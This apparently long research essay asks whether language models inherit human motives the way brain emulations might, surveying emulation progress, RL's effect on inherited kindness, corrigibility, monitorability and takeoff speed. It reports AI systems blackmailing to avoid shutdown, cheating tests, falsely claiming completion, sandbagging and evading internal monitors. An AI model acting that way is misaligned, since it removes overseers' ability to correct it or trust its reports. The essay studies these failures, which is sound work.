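Some researchers have proposed training networks on brain recordings as well as human-written text. Unlike text, brain recordings are direct evidence about the inner process, so training on them could in principle make a network's workings more human.

One simple way to do this would be to add a second term to the pretraining loss:

$$-\log q(x \mid c) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert b - Wh \rVert^2$$

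The first term is the usual loss. In the second, $b$ is the brain activity of a person reading the same text, $h$ is the network's activations, and $W$ is a matrix, also learned, that translates one into the other. $\lambda$ determines how much the match counts. A network that predicted the words perfectly would still have a high loss if its activations did not help predict the reader's brain activity. The constraint is loose, because activations can predict brain activity without sharing its mechanism.

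*WBE and DRL*, a page that Gwern Branwen started in 2018, collects early work of this kind and credits the general idea to an online commentator called starspawn0. In one example, a network learns from eye-tracking data where drivers look, so it doesn't have to discover which parts of a scene matter. A more ambitious version would show the same images to many people and record their brains. A network would then train to match one person after another until it could quickly adapt to anyone new. The aim is to learn what human brains have in common rather than to emulate a particular one.

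Branwen conceded that these methods usually didn't beat simpler ones with more data. He still thought it quite plausible that a network imitating human brains would reach human-level AI long before anyone emulated a brain. His forecast has held up better than Hanson's in one respect, since networks that imitate people in general are now far ahead of brain emulation. But those networks learned by imitating text, with almost no contribution from brain recordings.

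*Large language models suggest a path to ems* goes further and proposes training a network on recordings from brain implants. A rough guess in the post is that 100,000 electrode fibers per volunteer would be too many, given the medical risk, and that electrodes worn on a cap would record too little to be worth the trouble. The network would have modules arranged like brain regions. Researchers could test part of the idea without surgery by training one artificial network to copy another from a noisy, partial view of its internal activity. If the method failed even when engineers could inspect the copied network completely, it would be very unlikely to work with people. The post acknowledges that a network trained this way on human brains would probably be an em.

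Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on ambitious technologies, took up the related idea of "lo-fi" emulation at its workshops on brain emulation and AI safety. About thirty researchers attended the 2023 workshop near Oxford, where one project was called "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". Cannell argued there that brain emulation could compete with other routes to human-level AI only if it cost no more than they did. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes the next year's meeting in Berkeley and defines lo-fi approaches as whole-brain models built from partial data, brain samples or animal models.

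Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist who spoke at the Berkeley workshop, wants to train something like a language model on weeks of recordings of a rodent behaving naturally. The model would learn to predict what the animal and its neurons do next. Mitelut also proposes a kind of Turing test to judge whether the model's behavior is close enough to the animal's. Patrick Mineault, another speaker, estimated that about a million hours of neural recordings would correspond to a trillion tokens, and that there might be nearly enough data for this kind of training. Recordings from different animals are still hard to combine because no two animals have the same neurons in the same places.

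In November 2026, Stanford University announced the newest project of this kind, a plan to train a model on human brain scans (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). The researchers aim to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. They call the result a "digital twin of the human brain", by which they mean human brains in general.

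Stanford's scanners will measure blood flow and the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Zanichelli and colleagues say that noninvasive methods like these lack the detail needed for emulation, because they can't pick out individual neurons. The 14,000 hours are only 1.4 percent of Mineault's million hours, though hours from different kinds of scanner aren't equivalent. Scan data, like text, may also not be enough to show how the brain produced it.

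### How far scanning has come

The difficulty of emulating even tiny brains shows how far away human emulation is. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but they still can't emulate it. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. But Schons reports that the best recordings cover only half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, partly because the animal keeps moving its head.

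The most impressive demonstration of brain emulation involves fruit flies. In 2024, researchers built a model from the wiring diagram of a whole fly brain, and it correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and help start feeding. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model based on this work to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the virtual fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon calls this the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviors, though these are a small part of what a fly does. Schons notes that the 2024 model could not learn, fly or court a mate, and that most of its neurons were silenced so that they wouldn't interfere with feeding.

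Progress on mapping the brain's wiring has been faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Schons thinks the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human wiring diagram to cost a billion dollars. Automatic tracing of neurons is improving quickly, and he now sees a way to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute more cautiously estimates 10 to 15 years.

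Schons expects a convincing emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could easily be ten times higher, he adds, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives "a few decades". At the 2023 workshop, a speaker from the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, but nothing published since makes that look likely. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

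Learning may be the hardest part to copy. According to the 2026 memo, scientists have good equations for how signals pass between neurons from one moment to the next. They know much less about how connections change over hours and days, because methods that image individual synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same brain change. Most models therefore keep their connections fixed. The memo predicts that an emulation with fixed connections would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

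The first human emulation probably won't be a copy of a particular person, either. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, because they can't get enough from one, and he thinks the result will be generic. Like language models, it would then not match the part of Hanson's forecast about copying particular people. If its connections were also fixed, that would be another similarity to language models.

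## Would language models inherit human motives?

Some writers hoped that a mind copied from a person would be safer than one that engineers designed from scratch. If language models are crude copies of people, they might be safer for the same reasons. Nick Bostrom discusses three possible advantages of brain emulation in *Superintelligence*:

- Emulations would inherit human motives.
- People would understand how emulations perform better than they understand other kinds of AI.
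- The takeoff, meaning the rise from roughly human-level machines to vastly more capable ones, would be slower.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence. But people who had emulations would presumably go on to build other AI, and he found it unclear whether emulation reduces the total risk from both transitions.

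The claim about motives is older than the book. In June 2011, Richard Loosemore argued on the Extropy list, a mailing list about future technology, that designers might be able to control an AI's motives but not an uploaded human's. Sandberg (2011), in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, replied that designers would first have to work out which motives are safe, by starting from an incomplete list of acceptable behavior and looking for a motive that produces all of it without going wrong in situations nobody has imagined. Then they would have to implement it correctly while competing with other teams. Copying a person skips both steps, and Sandberg called human motivation "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor".

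### What a scan would copy

An emulation made from a detailed enough brain scan would inherit a person's motives as well as skills such as riding a bicycle, because both depend on circuits in the brain. The scan would capture the circuits behind compassion, shame and reluctance to hurt people, even if nobody knew where they were or how they worked.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, guesses in *Foom & Doom 2* that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and finding out is one of his main research aims. A brain scan would copy what the code built, so the people scanning wouldn't need to know the code.

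The scan has to include the brain regions that produce motives. Byrnes thinks that innate drives such as hunger and pain come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie beneath the cortex. An emulation that reproduced the cortex in detail but everything else only roughly might keep a person's intelligence and lose some of their decency. Similarly, damage to the frontal lobes sometimes makes patients callous or reckless while leaving their intelligence scores nearly normal. The claim about inherited motives is therefore strongest for accurate emulations, and the earliest emulations would probably be the least accurate.

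### What text carries instead

Suppose someone stops her car for a stray dog in the rain, takes it home, and writes online that she couldn't just leave it there. Her post contains a statement of value, some moral reasoning and perhaps a description of how she felt, but not whatever made her stop. A network trained on millions of such posts learns what people say about kindness, when they show it and how they justify it, but it has to develop its own mechanisms for producing the same words.

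People don't usually acquire motives by watching others. Byrnes imagines someone with no social instincts who sees a man named Ahmed standing in line for ice cream. The observer learns that the line exists, that Ahmed wants ice cream, and that people who stand there get some. This doesn't make him want to join the line unless he already likes ice cream. He could understand Ahmed's feelings and still not care about them, as a hunter can with a deer. Most people do care a little, because they have innate drives to fit in and to sympathize. Even when they imitate others, they do it because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

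Pretraining a network on kind replies makes it more likely to write kind replies, without any prior wish to imitate or to be liked. Byrnes thinks this is why chatbots seem fairly nice. He expects human-like desires, habits and beliefs to "come along for the ride", since they underlie the behavior that the network learns. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* applies this to people's drive to win approval. Byrnes says language models show behavior typical of that drive "at least to some extent" because imitation of humans shaped them.

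So Byrnes, who is pessimistic about AI overall, accepts a version of inherited motives for current language models. But they inherit something weaker than a drive, because a drive keeps producing feelings that a person learns from. A boy who tries bullying a classmate and feels sick afterward learns from that feeling without being told. If a language model goes on learning after its release, it can get this kind of correction only from feedback its developers or users provide. The model may have learned from text that people feel sick after being cruel, and may even have internal states that serve part of the same function, but nothing in pretraining gives it a built-in source of reward.

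### Kindness that lasts and kindness that doesn't

Byrnes also explains how later training could spoil what a model inherits. He divides a base model's behavior into three kinds. Some of it is nice and would stay nice in other circumstances. A little is nice only until betrayal becomes worthwhile. The rest is rude, incoherent or otherwise useless. The first kind is far more common than the second in human text, since most people who act nicely aren't planning to betray anyone.

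Training on human ratings removes rude and incoherent behavior, but it can't distinguish lasting kindness from treacherous kindness, because both look the same to a rater. Training that rewards success at difficult tasks by any available means may then favor the treacherous kind. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

The formula for reinforcement learning (RL) with a penalty makes this easier to see. Treat the starting model as a mixture of two characters, $g$, who is reliably honest, and $b$, who is honest only when it pays. At the optimum, training changes their relative weights as follows:

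$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(b)}{P_{\text{after}}(g)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(b)}{P_{\text{before}}(g)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for an output, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and each average runs over what that character would write. If both characters write the same things during training, the last fraction is 1 and their relative weights don't change. Now suppose that some tasks can be passed only by cheating, and that passing is worth 2 points. With $\beta = 0.5$, the fraction is $e^4$, or about 55. A character who made up 1 percent of the mixture now makes up about 36 percent. (A real network isn't a tidy mixture of two characters, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

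Byrnes gives a reason to think this damage was still limited when he wrote in 2025. He guesses that a model might give the right proof of a hard theorem with probability $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, and 30 percent after all later training. Pretraining would then account for about 156 of the 164 times the probability doubles. He concludes that models get nearly all their abilities from imitation.

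This is weaker evidence about motives than about abilities. If a model does something once in a thousand attempts, doubling that rate nine times makes it happen about half the time. Later training could therefore determine whether a model cheats even if it accounts for only a few percent of the total. Byrnes himself says people should worry more if this kind of RL is scaled up, and developers have since scaled it up.

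Byrnes worries most about a different technology. He expects future AI to learn as brains do, through RL from the start, with no stage at which observing people turns directly into acting like them. Such a system would have no inherited kindness to lose. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes's 2026 restatement of this view, suggested that AI trained by imitation might keep human social instincts during long, ambitious projects too. The commenter imagined capable adults who forget everything after an hour but can write. With obsessive note-taking, they might still invent new things, and their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. A language model with good notes might be in a similar position.

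This is a good reply if imitation alone can produce systems capable of such projects, because those systems could then be built without much of the training that favors treachery. But developers seem to have found that reinforcement learning makes models better at long tasks, so the models they sell aren't much like the people in the commenter's example.

### Would the characters stay human?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, puts his hope in the characters that a model plays, which he considers imitations of humans. He thinks there is some chance that they would remain humanlike on reflection, meaning that they would still have recognizably human values after a long period of learning mostly from their own writing. Developers would have to avoid using too much RL and avoid having the model play egregiously inhuman fictional characters. He admits that this isn't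 much of a theory of alignment, but he doesn't know of anything closer to a real one that would be ready in the next few years.

Nesov's argument doesn't require an AI's motives to match human ones closely. For an AI that controlled most of the world's resources, letting people live would use almost none of them, so even a slight preference for it might be enough. An AI could be selfish by human standards, keep nearly everything for itself, and leave humanity alone. Human survival is therefore much easier to achieve than an AI that shares all human values, though many people would consider survival on those terms a poor outcome.

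He also argues that strange machinery inside the network doesn't matter if the behavior is fine, because a model affects the world only through its behavior. One commenter replied that behavior is a reliable guide to what is inside only in familiar situations. Models trained to sound human have sometimes repeated the same phrase over and over, which no human writer would do. Nesov answers that the characters could repair such faults themselves by noticing where the model goes wrong and writing new training data for it.

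That might work, but the repairs would have to be very good. If each round of retraining preserved 99 percent of what makes a character humane, only about 37 percent would be left after 100 rounds. Human cultures also drift as people learn from one another, sometimes in terrible directions. But every child is born with roughly the same drives as its ancestors, so each generation starts from a similar place. A character that learns from its own writing has no such starting point unless developers provide one, for example by mixing old human text into each round.

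According to Nesov, characters with human values could build a more powerful and less human successor, for much the same reasons that people might. He therefore doesn't claim that humanlike AI would make everyone permanently safe, but sees it as a second chance to solve the same problem.

### Is the kindness a performance?

According to the actress argument, a network can predict a kind person without being kind, so the kindness a model displays is a performance. In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the character Simplicia tells her pessimistic tutor that she doesn't find this argument a compelling objection to making AI safe by imitating humans.

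Her doubts are reasonable, because an actress who plays a nurse is a danger to patients only if she has plans apart from the role, and it isn't clear that a network has any. The steering experiments on Claude also suggest that the "acting" is more than superficial, since changing an emotion inside the model changed its actions as well as its tone.

Those who compare a language model to an actress playing a kind nurse can reply that nobody has observed the model in the situations that matter most. It might behave kindly in millions of ordinary conversations and differently the first time it could get away with seizing control of something important. But people who are kind in everyday life also sometimes behave badly when they gain power, and we don't usually conclude that they were acting all along. Whether the kindness is sincere may matter less than whether it survives a large change of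 circumstances, and the same question applies to human motives.

### Are human motives safe?

Even a perfect copy of human motives would be reassuring only if human motives are safe, and people lie, seize power and fight for their lives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, another post by Byrnes, gives an argument for optimism: if people can bring about a good future, then AI that is humanlike enough probably can too, and if people can't, the future looks bad either way.

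This shows that humanlike AI could work out well, but not that it probably would. Human societies can function without everyone having good motives, partly because police, elections and bankruptcy constrain people, and partly because even tyrants have physical limits, such as needing sleep. Sandberg argued in 2011, in part, that people have long experience of building functioning societies out of unreliable humans. But that experience is with individuals of roughly similar abilities, so we can infer little from it about what an ordinary person would do if they could think a thousand times faster than everyone else.

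Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced AI that learns by imitation would probably not cause human extinction. Most of the objections they answer involve some subroutine inside the imitator. Without such a subroutine, a perfect imitator would do terrible things only as often as the people it imitates. This is reassuring about extinction, because hardly anyone tries to cause it, but less reassuring about smaller crimes. If one person in 100,000 would abuse a certain kind of access, a perfect imitator given that access a million times would abuse it about ten times.

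### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether models would harm a company to protect themselves or their goals. According to The Decoder, sixteen leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers each worked as an email agent at a simulated company. The models could read sensitive information and send messages without anyone's approval. In one scenario, a model discovers from the company's emails that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

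Many of the models threatened to expose him. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports the figure that made the study famous. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model, with these results for five of them:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
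| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

These rates come from a single scenario that Anthropic built to leave the models few other options, so they don't estimate how often models would blackmail anyone in normal use. The Jerusalem Post wrote in 2026 that misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Without either, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. The newspaper also notes that the models frequently disobeyed explicit instructions. Telling them not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

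The models may have inherited the human fear of death, but there are at least three other explanations. The model may have been protecting the goal it had been given, which a replacement might not pursue. Almost any system with a goal has this reason to avoid being shut down, whether or not it learned anything from people. It may also have been trying to complete its task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. Or it may have been continuing a story. An email archive that contains a looming shutdown and a secret affair reads like the setup for a thriller, and people have written many stories about machines that resist being switched off. In that case, the model would have inherited the behavior from those stories rather than from human motives.

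Two results help to choose between these explanations. In one version of the experiment, the emails made clear that the replacement would pursue the same goal, and many models still turned to blackmail, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to protect the goal. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. So it wasn't just playing along with what it took to be a test. But the runs may have differed in other ways, and a model playing a character in a thriller could also write that the situation was real, because the character would believe it.

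Anthropic didn't put people through the same scenario, so the study can't show whether the models behaved better or worse than humans would. An employee who learned he was about to lose his job would rarely resort to blackmail, but one who learned his boss was about to have him killed might well do so, and many people would forgive him.

Later results suggest that developers can change this behavior without removing whatever causes it. In a 2026 study of emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail scenario on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used blackmail in 22 percent of runs without steering, and steering it toward desperation more than tripled that rate. They noted that the version Anthropic released rarely uses blackmail.

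During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, some OpenAI agents sacrificed their own chances to help the others, which a strong fear of death doesn't explain. If models inherit a wish to survive from human text, RL can apparently make other aims matter more.

### Does a safe AI need human motives?

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that current methods will produce AI with strange desires, that the world that best satisfied those desires would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could create that world.

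Carlsmith isn't sure that the desires will be so strange. Language models learn what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" early in training, which makes it easier for later training to use those concepts. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them care about it. He also thinks that people who count each disturbing incident as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

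Carlsmith grants in his main argument that an AI's desires may be strange. He distinguishes two kinds of AI people might try to build. The first is a "sovereign" AI (Yudkowsky's term), which people would trust to shape the whole future and which wouldn't accept any correction. Its values would have to be almost exactly right, and Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should be trying to build it. The second is a "corrigible" AI, which follows instructions and lets people shut it down or change it. It only has to turn down the opportunities for serious misbehavior that it actually encounters.

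Carlsmith says that whether an AI takes such an opportunity depends on four things: how much it wants the power it would gain, how satisfied it is with its legitimate options, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears the consequences of failing. A strange desire for power isn't enough to make an AI take the opportunity if the other three factors outweigh it. Those factors are less likely to outweigh it if taking over would be easy, so he also wants developers to restrict what an AI can do.

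Carlsmith puts particular weight on aversion to certain methods. Someone who refuses to lie won't say something she knows is a lie, even if this will lead her to tell five lies next week. She isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells in her lifetime. Carlsmith would like AI to treat instructions in this way. An AI told to make money without breaking the law would reject an illegal plan because it is illegal, however profitable. Such an AI could have unusual reasons for its refusals. He compares it to software that recognizes images in ways people don't, and makes some mistakes that no person would make, but is still reliable enough to use.

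Human motives might even make an AI harder to correct. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, although they aren't planning to wipe out humanity. An AI with a normal human attitude to its own death would resist being shut down, so it wouldn't be corrigible. Developers who want an AI that accepts correction therefore have to change that attitude, even though an accurate copy of a person would include it.

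Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and that relying on such motives to keep AI smarter than humans from seizing power seems "extremely dangerous". In November 2025, he thought that models had so far misbehaved mainly for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task, but he warned that this could change quickly. The July 2026 attack mostly fits that description, since the agents were trying to learn how a test would score them. But it counts against his proposal, because the agents that raised ethical doubts rarely acted on them. Any aversion they had to hacking was too weak to outweigh their interest in the score.

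### What would have to be true

The claim about emulations holds for language models only if pretraining passes on something that produces kind behavior in unfamiliar situations, not just the kind words people use in familiar ones. The experiments on emotion concepts give this some support, since the states researchers found affect what a model does. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether those states would restrain a model in circumstances no human writer has faced.

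Developers would also have to select a decent character. An emulation has the motives of the person scanned, so its makers could choose someone with a long record of good behavior. A base model can write as almost anyone, including criminals and fictional robots, and the Assistant is partly a new character with no such record.

Later training would then have to leave those motives strong enough to matter. Language models differ most from unmodified brain emulations in this respect. An emulation would have both its abilities and its motives from the start, so its makers could put it to work without further training. Developers of language models use RL to add abilities that imitation doesn't provide, and the same rewards can change the model's goals.

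Finally, human motives would have to be good enough for the AI's powers and role. They probably are for a model that drafts letters under supervision, but ordinary human motives could be a poor fit for a model that runs as a million copies and must accept being switched off, even if it emulated a human mind perfectly.

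## Do the other safety claims made for emulations hold?

Bostrom also lists as advantages that brain emulations would be easier to understand than other AI and would rise past human level more slowly. Other writers add that emulations could help people deal with stranger machines later. One warning about the whole approach is that a partial copy of a person might be more dangerous than either a faithful copy or a machine designed from scratch.

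### Do we know what a copy of a person can do?

Employers use very little evidence to predict what people can do. A nurse who passes an exam on drug doses can almost certainly read a chart, find the right ward and notice that a patient has stopped breathing, though the exam tests none of these abilities. The prediction works because human abilities go together in familiar ways, which everyone has a lifetime's experience of.

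An accurate emulation would have the same bundles. Anna Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" for this sort of reason in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people and could use the same methods on emulations. The advantage shrinks once someone modifies the emulation. *Superintelligence 27* lists this as an objection, and Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

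The premise is that the copy's abilities and habits go together as a person's do, but in language models they often don't. Anthropic's Economic Index report estimates how much of each occupation Claude can do, and finds it proficient at large parts of the work of both data entry keyers and database architects. Those jobs require very different amounts of training, so people's sense of which job is harder is a poor guide to what Claude can do. As people would expect, though, the report also finds that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that take a person longer.

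Models also fail in ways that experience with people doesn't prepare anyone for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI agent that builds a test for secret scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check. The paper also cites developers' figures for impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Some human programmers would do the same, but few employers would expect it from someone so capable.

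Base models are also hard to predict because a bad answer may reflect the character in the text more than the network's limits.

Testing can partly replace this missing familiarity. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined putting copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. Developers can already do this with language models, repeatedly and without anyone's consent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test shows how a model acts in situations like the test, and familiarity with people was supposed to help predict how it would act in other situations.

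### Reading what the model writes to itself

Developers have also read the model's written reasoning as a substitute, but this became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its reasoning text better than Sol could and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, it could stay undetected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change "a substantial decrease".

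These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning, and Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. So the model appears to behave better, but its developers have less evidence about why.

Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs some of the network's layers repeatedly so that it can do more computing without producing more text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

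An emulation wouldn't provide a transcript of its thoughts either. Its makers would have to depend on knowing what people are like, backed up by recordings of simulated neurons that they might not understand. The decline in monitorability therefore doesn't make language models worse than emulations in this respect. It takes away something that had made up for their strangeness. (Keeping incriminating thoughts to oneself is also a very human thing to do, which is not much comfort.)

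### Would progress past human level be slow?

A slow takeoff would give people time to notice problems and fix them. One reason to expect it from emulations is that nobody would understand the copied brain well enough to redesign it. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part disturbs the rest. Eth argues that this messiness and the limits of the brain's design would restrict how fast an emulation could become more intelligent. Improvement would then come mainly from better hardware, which would let emulations run faster and in greater numbers.

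*Superintelligence 27* mentions another possible reason to expect a slower takeoff with emulations. If they need enormous amounts of computing, the world won't have much spare hardware to run extra copies when the first one works. But it calls the case for a slower takeoff unclear, and notes that a slow one could leave many competing groups with powerful AI, which Bostrom also considered dangerous.

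Shulman identified a weak point in the argument from messiness when he proposed a way to improve emulations. Someone could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or the software equivalent of different drugs, then keep the best performers and delete the rest, without needing to know why a change helped.

Developers improve language models in much the same way, using a far more efficient search that doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. Opacity therefore hasn't made the models hard to improve, although it does make them hard to check.

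Language models have quickly become able to complete longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. This is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which would still leave a large increase. By May 2026, the newest model on METR's chart had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

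A doubling of this horizon isn't a doubling of intelligence. Suppose a model has a constant chance $h$ of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task of $t$ minutes is $e^{-ht}$, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

On this simple model, a horizon of 3.5 minutes means a failure rate of about 0.2 per minute, and a horizon of 214 minutes means about 0.003. Much of the improvement could come from making fewer mistakes, without any new kind of thinking. But an agent that makes very few mistakes over a long project can do much that an unreliable one can't.

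Scores in mathematics have jumped more sharply. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems maintained by Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections could hardly explain so large a gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that, more generally, models are mastering within months tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years.

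Hardware accounts for some of the improvement, because companies have also spent far more on chips. The scores don't show how much came from hardware and how much from better training, but either way they are hard to reconcile with slow progress. The scores also come from models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The original argument fits base models somewhat better, since developers improve them largely by adding computing power and text, and the supply of human text is limited.

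### Is AI speeding up its own development?

People worry most about a takeoff in which AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one faster. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is less independent than an outside rating would be.

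The effect on overall speed is smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes research as significantly faster with AI assistance, but the company doesn't yet believe AI has doubled its pace.

Both findings can be true, because speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

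$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law. If half the work is programming and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. If the 26 percent of research that Claude leads took no time, and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has run into this limit. Claude produces code faster than people can review it, so review now holds up the work.

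The people who still check the work slow progress, though not for the reason Eth and Salamon gave for emulations. They would slow it less if companies let models do the checking. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched three futures: the trend stalls, AI makes small companies enormously productive under human direction, or AI develops its successors by itself. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, and places itself on the second path. How long it stays there depends partly on whether anyone can trust AI to do safety research.

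### Could the copies help with what comes next?

Bostrom worried about a second transition after emulation, because AI designed from scratch could eventually outperform any copy of a brain.

Eth replied that the second transition would go better if emulations could help. People would probably choose to upload unusually intelligent and ethical people. With enough hardware, those emulations could think much faster than anyone else, which would give them more time to work out how to build the next AI safely. They could also answer far more questions about human values, and give far more feedback on an AI's behavior, than biological people could. Eth thought that if a team like that couldn't solve the problem, ordinary humans would be even less likely to.

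Salamon illustrates the advantage of speed with a hypothetical country that is four years ahead of its rivals and whose emulations run a thousand times faster than a person. The country would have 4,000 years of thinking time before its rivals caught up. The extra time would help less with work that has to wait on the outside world, such as a week-long training run.

Eth saw that this could go wrong in the economy Robin Hanson describes, where employers copy the most profitable workers, who may not be the most ethical. Fierce competition to build the next AI could also push companies to neglect safety.

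The argument depends on helpers that are fast, want what people want, and have judgment people can rely on. Language models are fast. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers tested how much safety work the models can do.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain other models to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or simply copied a stronger model's behavior.

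For each test $b$, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that the method covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of this number over several tests, so they couldn't succeed by fixing only one symptom. If a method covers 90 percent of the distance on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is zero.

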